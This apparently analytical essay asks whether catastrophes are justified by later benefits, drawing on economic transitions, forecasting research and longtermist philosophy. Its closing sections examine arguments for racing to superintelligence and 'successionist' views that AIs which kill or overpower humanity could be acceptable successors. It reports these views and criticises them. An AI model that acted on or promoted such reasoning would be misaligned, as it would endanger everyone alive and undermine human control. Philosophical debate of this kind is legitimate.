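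Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) found that the main obstacle to completing reforms was usually people who had gained from the first reforms, rather than those who had lost. When a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic oil prices low, for instance, anyone with the right connections could buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. Managers, bankers and officials who profited this way had good reason to keep the reforms incomplete. Governments that faced more elections and depended on broader coalitions tended to reform further.

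This counts against the view that leaders must be protected from the public until the benefits arrive. Polish voters repeatedly removed governments in the 1990s, but reform continued. Hellman's finding also suggests why a trough might last longer than planned, since some powerful people may be doing very well in it.

The long-run results are mixed but mostly good. In *Transition, height and well-being* (2021), Alícia Adserà and colleagues found that people born in former communist countries around the start of the reforms grew up about a centimetre shorter than those born somewhat earlier or later, which suggests serious deprivation in infancy. The same people are now better educated and more satisfied with their lives than their counterparts.

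### Factories that adopted AI

Economists use the J-curve for smaller changes too. When a country devalues its currency, its trade balance often gets worse before it improves, because imports immediately cost more while buyers take time to switch to local goods. New technology can have a similar effect. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity in the United States. The researchers it describes think such figures first understate productivity growth and later overstate it. Firms spend money on training and reorganisation, and the statistics count that spending but not the know-how it creates. If so, much of the dip is measurement error, and there is less real harm for later gains to offset.

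McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a real dip in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 28,500 factories in 2021 about technologies such as machine vision and AI-based scheduling. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, then followed their growth until 2021. They measured AI use in standard deviations, with one standard deviation being a typical difference between businesses.

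Between 2012 and 2017, each additional unit of AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity. In the 2021 survey, AI use led factories to pile up unfinished goods, buy robots and cut jobs. One method gives a productivity loss of 44%, but it applies only to the roughly 3% of sampled factories that adopted AI only because their managers saw no shortage of AI skills. The researchers don't treat that figure as typical.

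From 2017 to 2021, firms that already used AI grew faster than others. Each unit of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker, while the sector as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. The two productivity measures differ, but a 0.3% gain doesn't seem to fully offset a 2% loss. McElheran and colleagues say they can't identify when the returns become positive overall.

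Young firms did best, and they seem to have had little or no dip in productivity. Taken literally, the estimates imply that AI use lowered productivity up to 2017 only in firms older than about 13 years. Over the next four years, each unit of AI use added about 0.8% to productivity growth in a ten-year-old firm, 0.3% in a 25-year-old firm and nothing in a firm about 46 years old. Firms that were trying to expand into new markets also lost less at first.

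As in Poland and Russia, the biggest losses did not lead to the biggest gains. In the study, older factories that adopted AI tended to abandon useful management habits, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor, and this accounts for roughly half of their fall in productivity. A factory that kept those habits might have had the benefits of AI with a much smaller dip. The data don't follow individual workers, so nobody can tell whether those who lost their jobs were among those the firms hired later.

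### The cases that left no record

Another limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that the study measures later growth only in firms that were still in business in 2021. Suppose 100 firms each produce 100 units, and all of them adopt a risky technology. Twenty go bankrupt, and the other 80 now produce 110 units each. A researcher who looks only at the survivors finds a 10% gain, although total output has fallen by 12%. McElheran and colleagues warn that the true long-term effects could be less favorable than their estimates. The abstract of the Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* is less cautious and refers to "causal evidence" for the whole J-curve.

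This mistake is called survivorship bias, and it is worse in history because a society that fails may leave few records or none. Even the spread of farming in Europe included many failures. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Stephen Shennan and colleagues, 2013) estimated past populations from radiocarbon dates and found that in many regions they rose after farming arrived and then crashed. A graph that runs from the first farmers to modern Europeans omits the communities that died out in between.

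Leaving out failed transitions can reverse the result of a break-even calculation. Suppose 100 societies each lose 10 units during a transition. Twenty recover and gain 100, while the other 80 collapse and lose a further 1,000 units they would otherwise have had. If only the 20 leave records, a historian sees a net gain of 90 in every case, although the average across all 100 is a loss of 790.

The historical record can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. People can therefore study only disasters that humanity survived, whether its chances had been excellent or poor.

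The Black Death is a case where mass death did cause a gain. It killed between a third and a half of the people in England, and labourers' real wages then rose steeply because each survivor had more land to work. The figure Crafts uses for the effect of population on pre-industrial wages implies that losing a third of the population would raise wages by nearly a quarter. An economy that depends less on a fixed supply of land would not benefit in the same way. Even for medieval England, the wage figures cover only the people who survived.

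## How far ahead can a payoff be predicted?

English labourers earned more after the Black Death without having to forecast anything, but someone who defends a catastrophe in advance has to predict the gain, perhaps centuries ahead, and how things would go without the harm.

There is little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explains that a proper test takes at least ten years to produce a result. Most arguments on the subject therefore rely on anecdotes, such as optimists' lists of predictions that came true and sceptics' lists of embarrassing failures.

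### Forecasts checked after 25 years

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers after the last deadline had passed, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Both groups estimated how likely it was that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance. Within 25 years, 12% of the nuclear possibilities and 23% of the border changes had happened.

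Each score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The "simple rule" in the table uses the actual frequency of such events as the forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

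| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts did well. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Expertise made no difference to the border forecasts, where errors also grew two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts. If that trend continued, border forecasts made a little over fifty years ahead would be no better than giving every outcome a 50% chance.

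Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so better conditions might have produced better forecasts. But they also admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the non-experts, so the experts would have scored worse on that question if such a war had broken out.

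These results show that some 25-year forecasts are useful, but a planner's forecast is harder in two ways. Tetlock's forecasters only had to predict what would happen, whereas a planner has to compare two futures, only one of which can ever be observed. A planner also has to predict whether people will live better, which is much less definite than whether a country will test a bomb. Mao's forecast about British steel was nearly right, but it was no guide to how well people in China would live.

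### What happens to promised benefits

Tetlock's forecasters had little to gain from any particular answer, but people who propose a project usually want it to go ahead. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared estimates with results for 2,062 public investments, including railways, roads, dams and power plants. With the eight project types weighted equally, costs averaged about 43% more than estimated and benefits about 17% less. Railways cost 40% more than estimated and delivered about a third less benefit. The estimates for roads were much closer, with costs 24% higher and benefits 4% lower than estimated.

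Errors of this size can turn a good plan into a bad one. A project with estimated costs of 10 and benefits of 15 looks worthwhile. With average errors, it costs 14.3 and brings in about 12.5.

Flyvbjerg and Bester find that forecasting errors mostly make projects look better than they turn out to be, whereas honest mistakes alone would make projects turn out better than expected about as often as worse. They attribute the pattern to optimism and to the temptation to make a project look good enough to win approval. Other researchers can't freely inspect their data, and the benefit figures cover only a project's first year because few agencies measure later benefits. A believer in J-curves might say that she expects a first-year shortfall. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that projects which start below their forecast tend to stay below it. That is a good answer for projects such as railways, but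 it can't settle whether a revolution's early harms will lead to later benefits.

Flyvbjerg and Bester's main remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts from the record of similar projects instead of the details of the new one. A city planning a 1 billion metro would first look up what earlier metros cost compared with their estimates. If the average overrun was 40%, it should expect to pay 1.4 billion. If it wants only a small risk of going over budget, it should allow for an overrun that most earlier projects stayed within. Flyvbjerg and Bester also want independent audits, and consequences for forecasters whose estimates are badly wrong.

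A government that proposed a dead zone could use the same method, but it would have to decide which earlier cases count as similar. A defender of the plan will want to leave out the Great Leap Forward, arguing that her plan is different. Every metro planner can make the same argument about a new metro, and the method is meant to keep that argument from deciding the budget.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

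When an analyst recommends the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if she is unbiased. Suppose two plans are each worth 100, and her estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 80 or 120. Each estimate is right on average. But if she reports the higher one, she will report 120 three-quarters of the time and 80 the rest, when both estimates are low. Her average report is 110, so she overestimates the chosen plan by 10 on average. If her estimates were off by 40 instead of 20, she would overestimate it by 20 on average.

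If estimates are unbiased, the plan chosen for having the highest estimate can't, on average, do better than that estimate and will usually do worse. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is really best, while its true value is no higher than the best plan's. So the chosen plan's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate exceeds its own true value. For the best plan, that difference averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so for the chosen plan it averages zero or more.

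The optimizer's curse gets stronger with more plans. If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen plan is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 1.54 with ten. The curse gets weaker when one plan is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In one of their examples, three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally put the average overestimate in this example at 0.22 standard deviations, then raised it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

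People who compare a dead zone with ordinary life are especially prone to this error because they know roughly what ordinary life is like but can only guess at the alternatives. Suppose staying as we are is worth 100, and ten proposed transitions are each really worth 90. If the estimates of the transitions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will look better than staying as we are, and the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 121 on average. If all ten estimates depended on the same mistaken theory, picking the highest would add less error, but every estimate would share the theory's mistake.

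Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one would have expected before the analysis. In the standard case with normal distributions, the corrected value is

prior average + w × (estimate − prior average),

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Suppose similar transitions have lowered value by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An enthusiastic study says that a new one will raise value by 30, but its error has a standard deviation of 30. Then w is 100 / (100 + 900), or 0.1, and the corrected estimate is −10 + 0.1 × 40 = −6. The study improves the outlook slightly but doesn't make the plan a good one.

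Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities should come from. Planners of a metro can take them from other metros, but any prior for replacing a whole civilisation is mostly guesswork, and a defender of the plan can choose one that makes it look good.

### How effects wash out

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore assumed that no reasonable person would be guided "by any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most" (quoted in Tarsney, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, 2022). Tarsney knows of no data on the accuracy of forecasts over more than a century, and instead models how fast people's influence on the future would have to fade before the far future stopped mattering to their decisions.

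Suppose someone tries to put the world into a better state and keep it there. A later event such as a war might destroy the improvement, or the same improvement might come about in some other way. After either event, what the person did no longer makes a difference. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the effect still matters after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1% a year, this is about 37% after a century and less than one in 20,000 after a millennium.

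This greatly changes the break-even calculation. The earlier example compared a loss of 10 units with a 10% improvement on normal life, which was worth 100 units if it lasted 1,000 years. The table shows what the same improvement is worth if later events can cancel it.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Value over 1,000 years | Value over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,000 |
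| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |

At the highest rate, the improvement is worth no more than the harm, even if it is certain to begin and could not have come any other way. Making the future a thousand times longer adds almost nothing to the improvement's value. A defender who relies on a vast future therefore needs evidence that the improvement will both happen and last.

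Tarsney tests the model on a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney estimates the increase by supposing that all of humanity's labour for those thousand years could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so it adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the probability of survival. Tarsney thinks this estimate is far too pessimistic, but uses it to make the test hard.

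Whether the grant is worthwhile then depends on r and on how large the future could be. If humanity stays on Earth with a constant population of ten billion, the extinction grant does more expected good only if r is below about one in 50 million a year. If people instead spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star, the number of inhabited stars grows with the cube of time and the threshold rises to roughly one in 7,000 a year.

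Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it favours the long-term grant. In the galactic version, the expected benefit is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by 100 multiplies the benefit by 100 million. If r is one in 1,000 a year, the grant yields only three or four years of healthy life. But a one-in-10,000 chance that r is really one in 100,000 adds more than 30,000 expected years, which makes the grant easily the better choice. In a talk about the paper, Tarsney called longtermism "mostly robust" to the challenge, but cautioned that this conclusion may depend largely on very small probabilities of enormous futures. For people unwilling to base decisions on such probabilities, the case for longtermism depends on factual assumptions that could easily be wrong.

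The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In "The Scope of Longtermism", he accepts that the far future sometimes matters most, as in the search for large asteroids. Astronomers could count the asteroids, calculate their orbits and estimate the damage, and an impact that killed everyone would have a permanent effect. But Thorstad argues that few decisions are like this. For most actions, the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as its size grows, and there is too little evidence to show whether the effect would be good or bad. Economists looking for events whose effects lasted for centuries have found only a limited number, and critics dispute the statistics behind several of them.

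A dead zone would be large enough to affect people for centuries, so Thorstad's doubt about the size of long-term effects is weaker here than for an ordinary donation. His doubt about their direction is just as strong. People can agree that a nuclear war would still matter in 2300 without agreeing that it would leave anyone alive then better off.

### When ignorance cancels out

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) gives an extreme example of an unforeseeable effect. A bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that every act has unforeseeable consequences far larger than the ones people can foresee. If consequences are all that matter, people seem to have no idea what they should do.

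Hilary Greaves answered part of this worry in "Cluelessness" (2016). Someone who helps a stranger across a road might set off a chain of events that leads to the birth of a tyrant, but walking past might equally do so. Nothing makes that outcome more likely in one case than in the other, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, and the visible good of helping remains as a reason to help. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

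She thinks other cases are harder. A donation that saves children from malaria may change the size of a population, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them. Because these arguments are about different things, nobody has reason to think they balance exactly. In such a case of complex cluelessness, people can't ignore the unknown effects.

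Dead zones are among the harder cases. A defender can argue that disaster removes institutions that block progress, while a critic can point to lost knowledge and further wars. Even well-informed people make very different guesses about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists who are good at short-range forecasting) about long-run threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, and neither group persuaded the other much during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

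Some philosophers think that evidence this weak supports only a range of probabilities. Suppose the probability that a catastrophe would make a vast future more likely could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. On one common rule, an option is better only if it is better at every probability in the range. If the future at stake is large enough, the catastrophe is better than avoiding it at 70% but worse at 30%, so neither option is better overall.

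This removes the planner's argument that expected value requires the sacrifice, but it doesn't show that refusing is better in the long run. The same reasoning would make it unclear whether one should buy malaria nets, which many people will see as a reason to doubt the rule. People who think killing is wrong for other reasons are in a better position, because their objection doesn't depend on far-future consequences.

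### Extinction lasts by itself

Some long-term effects are much easier to predict than others. If everyone dies, nothing further has to happen for the loss to continue. In Tarsney's model, only a rare event could cancel it, such as another intelligent species evolving or arriving from elsewhere. The flourishing that is supposed to follow a dead zone is harder to predict because survivors have to feed themselves, rebuild industry, avoid another war, set up decent institutions and keep them for centuries. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance, given success in the ones before, the chance of completing them all would be about 33%.

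Such a calculation can be too pessimistic, because people who fail at one step may get to try again, and good institutions may become more secure with age. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions other than extinction could also last a very long time once established. But those conditions include tyranny as well as freedom, and a catastrophe might bring about either.

The result depends heavily on how long the gains last compared with the losses. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, so that it can expect another 10,000 normal years, worth one unit each. A dead zone loses 10 units and is certain to bring a 10% improvement, but each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that later events cancel the improvement. The improvement is then worth about 100 units, for an apparent net gain of 90. If the dead zone also adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance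 of immediate extinction, the expected loss is another 90 units, which offsets the gain.

The asymmetry can also support accepting a harm. If a hardship that caused a loss of 10 units cut the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point, it would save 100 units, and nobody would have to predict what later generations would do with their survival. Its defender would still have to show that the threat was real and that nothing milder would remove it. Unlike Mao, whose war would have put humanity's survival at risk, she would be asking people to suffer to protect it.

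## Is the arrival of advanced AI worth a catastrophe for people alive now?

A hardship that protects people from extinction is easier to defend than one that risks it, yet some writers argue for risking extinction to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. One argument is that superintelligence might cure people alive now of disease and old age, so the gamble could be in their own interest. Another is that AIs might replace humanity and build a better civilisation. The two are easy to confuse because both involve accepting a chance that everyone dies. But if the gamble is for the benefit of people alive now, nothing makes up for their deaths if it fails. Only in the argument about successors could a later good make up for extinction.

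### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies sometimes make. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation she will die within months, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. A world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

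His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

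(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97.1%. Even at a 97% risk, the launch gives each person an average of 42 years, because the rare successes are so long.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better on average if

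x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% threshold depends on something close to a cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33.3%, or to 66.7% if life after the launch were also twice as good. With a near-cure for ageing and life twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

### How long to wait

Waiting could make the launch safer, so the practical question is usually when to launch. Bostrom lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, his equations imply that people should stop waiting once it reaches

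(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety progress reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in this model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start. Waiting another year would then add about two percentage points to the chance of success. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, which cancels the benefit.

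The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Safety progress per year | Risk if launched now | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | none | 29 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
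| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast. It is also pointless when progress is very slow, unless the risk is high. With no progress and no discounting, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if the risk is 95% and never to launch if it is 99%.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life count for little, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully, so the best delay gets longer. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. With a 50% risk, 10% progress and 3% discounting, making life after the launch twice as good shortens the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, the delay rises to 8.4 years.

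The model probably overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5%, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people now alive are fairly young and won't die for decades. With today's death rate of just under 0.8%, the best delay under the formula lasts until the risk falls to about 6%, which takes 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is between 9 and 20 years.

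Later versions of the model separate the time before a superintelligence is built from a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly and use its help. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

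His analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to more secretive or less careful developers. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading if based on the simple model, which shows only when life expectancy goes up.

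### Whose operation is it?

A heart patient chooses her own operation, whereas a superintelligence could be launched without the consent of the people it puts at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

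When another reader made a version of this complaint, Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision and that an analysis can still inform whoever has to choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but much of the surgery comparison's appeal comes from the patient's consent. The average resident's expected gain would not excuse a surgeon who operated on a whole town, including everyone who refused.

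Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only people alive now count. Bostrom states this condition clearly near the start of the paper, but people can easily quote the surgery comparison without it. When a reader predicted that they would, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

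The averages also hide large differences between people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to every life. An old woman with 8 years left would gain life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe was below 71%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if it was below 22%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. The view that life beyond about seventy adds little would favor moving more slowly, but Bostrom rejects it because people would no longer be frail at seventy.

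His calculations assume that every survivor gets the new medicine. If only one survivor in 100 lived for 1,400 years and the others still had 40, the threshold would fall from 97% to 25%, and 99 people in 100 would have run that risk without living any longer.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found a worse problem in a footnote, where Bostrom lets the risk represent the share of humanity expected to die. The simple model then favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Many people would agree, but they would be relying on a moral constraint that the model doesn't contain. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think a 97%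 chance of killing everyone is worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because the second outcome would leave 240 million survivors to continue humanity.

### Children and everyone after them

When an operation fails, the patient's children survive her, but a failed launch of advanced AI would kill them too. Bostrom considers whether concern for relatives should change the best launch date. A grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want to hurry for his dying father's sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right about timing, but it doesn't address the objection of a parent who would accept a 50% risk of death for herself but never for herself and her daughter together.

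Bostrom's calculation counts only the welfare of people already alive, so it also leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. Häggström says he cares about future generations. In the online discussion, Bostrom defended the narrow approach as one part of a more complex moral view, and pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people of the distant future. Another participant replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

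Even a small concern for later generations greatly changes the model's results. One reader reran it for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay for people alive now is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can delay launch by 11 years, which lowers the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

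Another objection is that ordinary research might cure ageing without a launch. If someone had a 50% chance of living to see such a cure, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. Bostrom agrees that a cure would justify a longer wait, and he models what would happen if death rates dropped, but he gives no probability for the cure. Some readers also objected that death is not the worst possible result, since a superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel people could keep everyone else alive and miserable. If 1,400 years of such a life are as bad as 1,400 ordinary years are good, a 3% chance of them would cancel the 40 years people already expect.

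### Could successors carry on?

Bostrom's model assigns no value to anything that happens after everyone dies. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that a consistent utilitarian should assign some. The usual longtermist case for delaying AI is that extinction would destroy almost all future value, while a delay would only postpone it slightly. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that wipes out all complex life. But AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could go on to fill the galaxy with their own civilisation. Someone who counts the welfare of all sentient beings equally has no built-in reason to prefer that their descendants be human.

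He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an attachment to the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise. He accepts that one could make a utilitarian case for delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious, that they will suffer, or that they will pursue worse goals than people do. But he complains that advocates of delay rarely supply evidence for such claims.

Barnett calls the deaths of people alive now a disaster, but he thinks their interests are a reason to move faster unless the risk of extinction is high. Suppose a ten-year pause cut that risk from 2% to 1%. By his figures, about 680 million people, or more than 8% of humanity, would die of other causes during the pause, in exchange for a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of everyone dying. That comparison assumes that without the pause, AI could have saved all of them, including those who would die in the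 first year.

His point about the asteroid is sound, but it doesn't remove the utilitarian case for delay. Suppose the future will last a million years and an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one. Cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point is then worth 1,000 years of human civilisation, far more than the ten years the delay might lose. If an AI civilisation would instead be worth 110% as much, a takeover would be the better outcome, so the verdict depends on a comparison between two civilisations that nobody has seen.

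Barnett thinks people should suspend judgement about whether a future of human descendants or one of AIs would be better. Several critics answer that human descendants are the safer choice, because they inherit genes and culture and so are likely to share many of the values people hold now. He replies that AIs will learn from human writing and may inherit some of those values too. The critics have a reasonable case that children would preserve more of these values than machines would. But this shows only that the future would be better by present human standards, and Barnett asks why those standards should decide the matter.

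### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, goes further and asks what kind of AI people should want to replace them. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and forms of life instead of pursuing one fixed goal forever. He calls this growing range of powers "potentia". He thinks that permanent human rule is unrealistic and would prevent goods far greater than any human could know.

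These conditions exclude many possible AIs, including one that killed everyone and then made paperclips. Faggella has also said that he would rather slow the race than let companies build an unworthy successor by accident. But the conditions describe only the successor, not how it should come to power. As with the replacement objection to utilitarianism, the promised civilisation could be wonderful without giving anyone a reason to kill the people already here, since an AI that met both conditions could share the universe with them.

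Writers on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and philosophy, use "successionism" for the view that AIs should replace humanity. One critic distinguishes giving up control, where AIs make the important decisions, from giving up existence, where only AIs are left to experience anything. People could reasonably give up some control without giving up existence, for example by letting an incorruptible AI award a town's building contracts.

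The same critic imagines someone walking through a forest with a stranger who proposes to replace it with plastic plants. The walker says real plants are good because of their smell, their growth and the sound of their leaves in the wind, and the stranger offers plastic plants with more of each. The walker suspects that something would still be missing. Some proposed definitions of value fail in a similar way. For example, if value is defined as complexity, and complexity is measured by how hard a thing is to describe, random noise gets the highest score.

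A reader objected that a better forest would not be plastic. It might have more kinds of animals, no mosquitoes, and the giant American chestnuts that a fungus has nearly wiped out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing could improve on what exists, but the parable works better as a warning about irreversible choices. A town can replant a forest after a bad experiment with plastic, but people who hand everything to a successor because it scores well on a faulty definition won't be around to correct the mistake.

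Another LessWrong critic appeals to her own loyalties instead of a neutral argument. She prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter and kinder people could replace them. She feels the same about humanity. One reader answered that people also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, which most try to resist. An inborn preference is not automatically good, but wanting one's children to live harms nobody, and few people wish they could lose that desire.

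### Dying out and being gone

In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes the process of dying out, including the pain, fear and lives cut short, from the state of being extinct, in which no human beings exist. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. On a further-loss view, the absence of human beings is also bad, perhaps because many happy people never live or because important work remains unfinished.

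Successors can make up only for the absence that follows extinction. If AIs killed 8 billion people and then built a magnificent civilisation, someone with a further-loss view might think the absence mattered less, but the process would have been just as terrible. On the equivalence view, the new civilisation would not make the extinction any less bad. Barnett compares an AI takeover with the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and is replaced. The comparison is fair for the end states, but the processes are very different, because most people in an ordinary generation live out their lives, while a takeover would kill children along with their grandparents.

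AI could replace humanity without a catastrophe. One LessWrong reader imagines people fifty years from now who have long known a wise and compassionate AI and freely choose it as their descendant instead of having children. As with Tännsjö's blissful robots, the change need not harm anyone if people died in old age.

### Successors without experiences

An AI civilisation might build cities, prove theorems and write moving poems about joy without experiencing anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children", because nobody would be there to enjoy its marvels.

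Many philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. If they are right, some AIs could be conscious. Other philosophers think consciousness requires a living body or a particular kind of brain. No accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious, and its own reports are weak evidence, because an AI that learned to write from human texts would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

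If welfare consists of experiences, a deferred-benefit argument is weaker when AI without experiences replaces humans than when humans go through a famine or a war. Survivors of a famine or a war can recover and enjoy the peace, but a period without any experience contains no one to benefit. Knowledge, energy use or economic output might follow a perfect J-curve while happiness stayed at zero from the moment humans disappeared.

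If machines that felt nothing replaced all conscious life, there would be no guarantee that experience would return. People usually expect recovery after a catastrophe because survivors want better lives. Hungry survivors plant crops, and unhappy people try to change their lives. Machines without feelings would not suffer from lacking them and might have no reason to create beings that felt something. They could do so by accident or because their goals happened to require it, and evolution might eventually produce new conscious animals if the machines left enough of nature standing. But a defender who promises a recovery would need a different reason to expect one.

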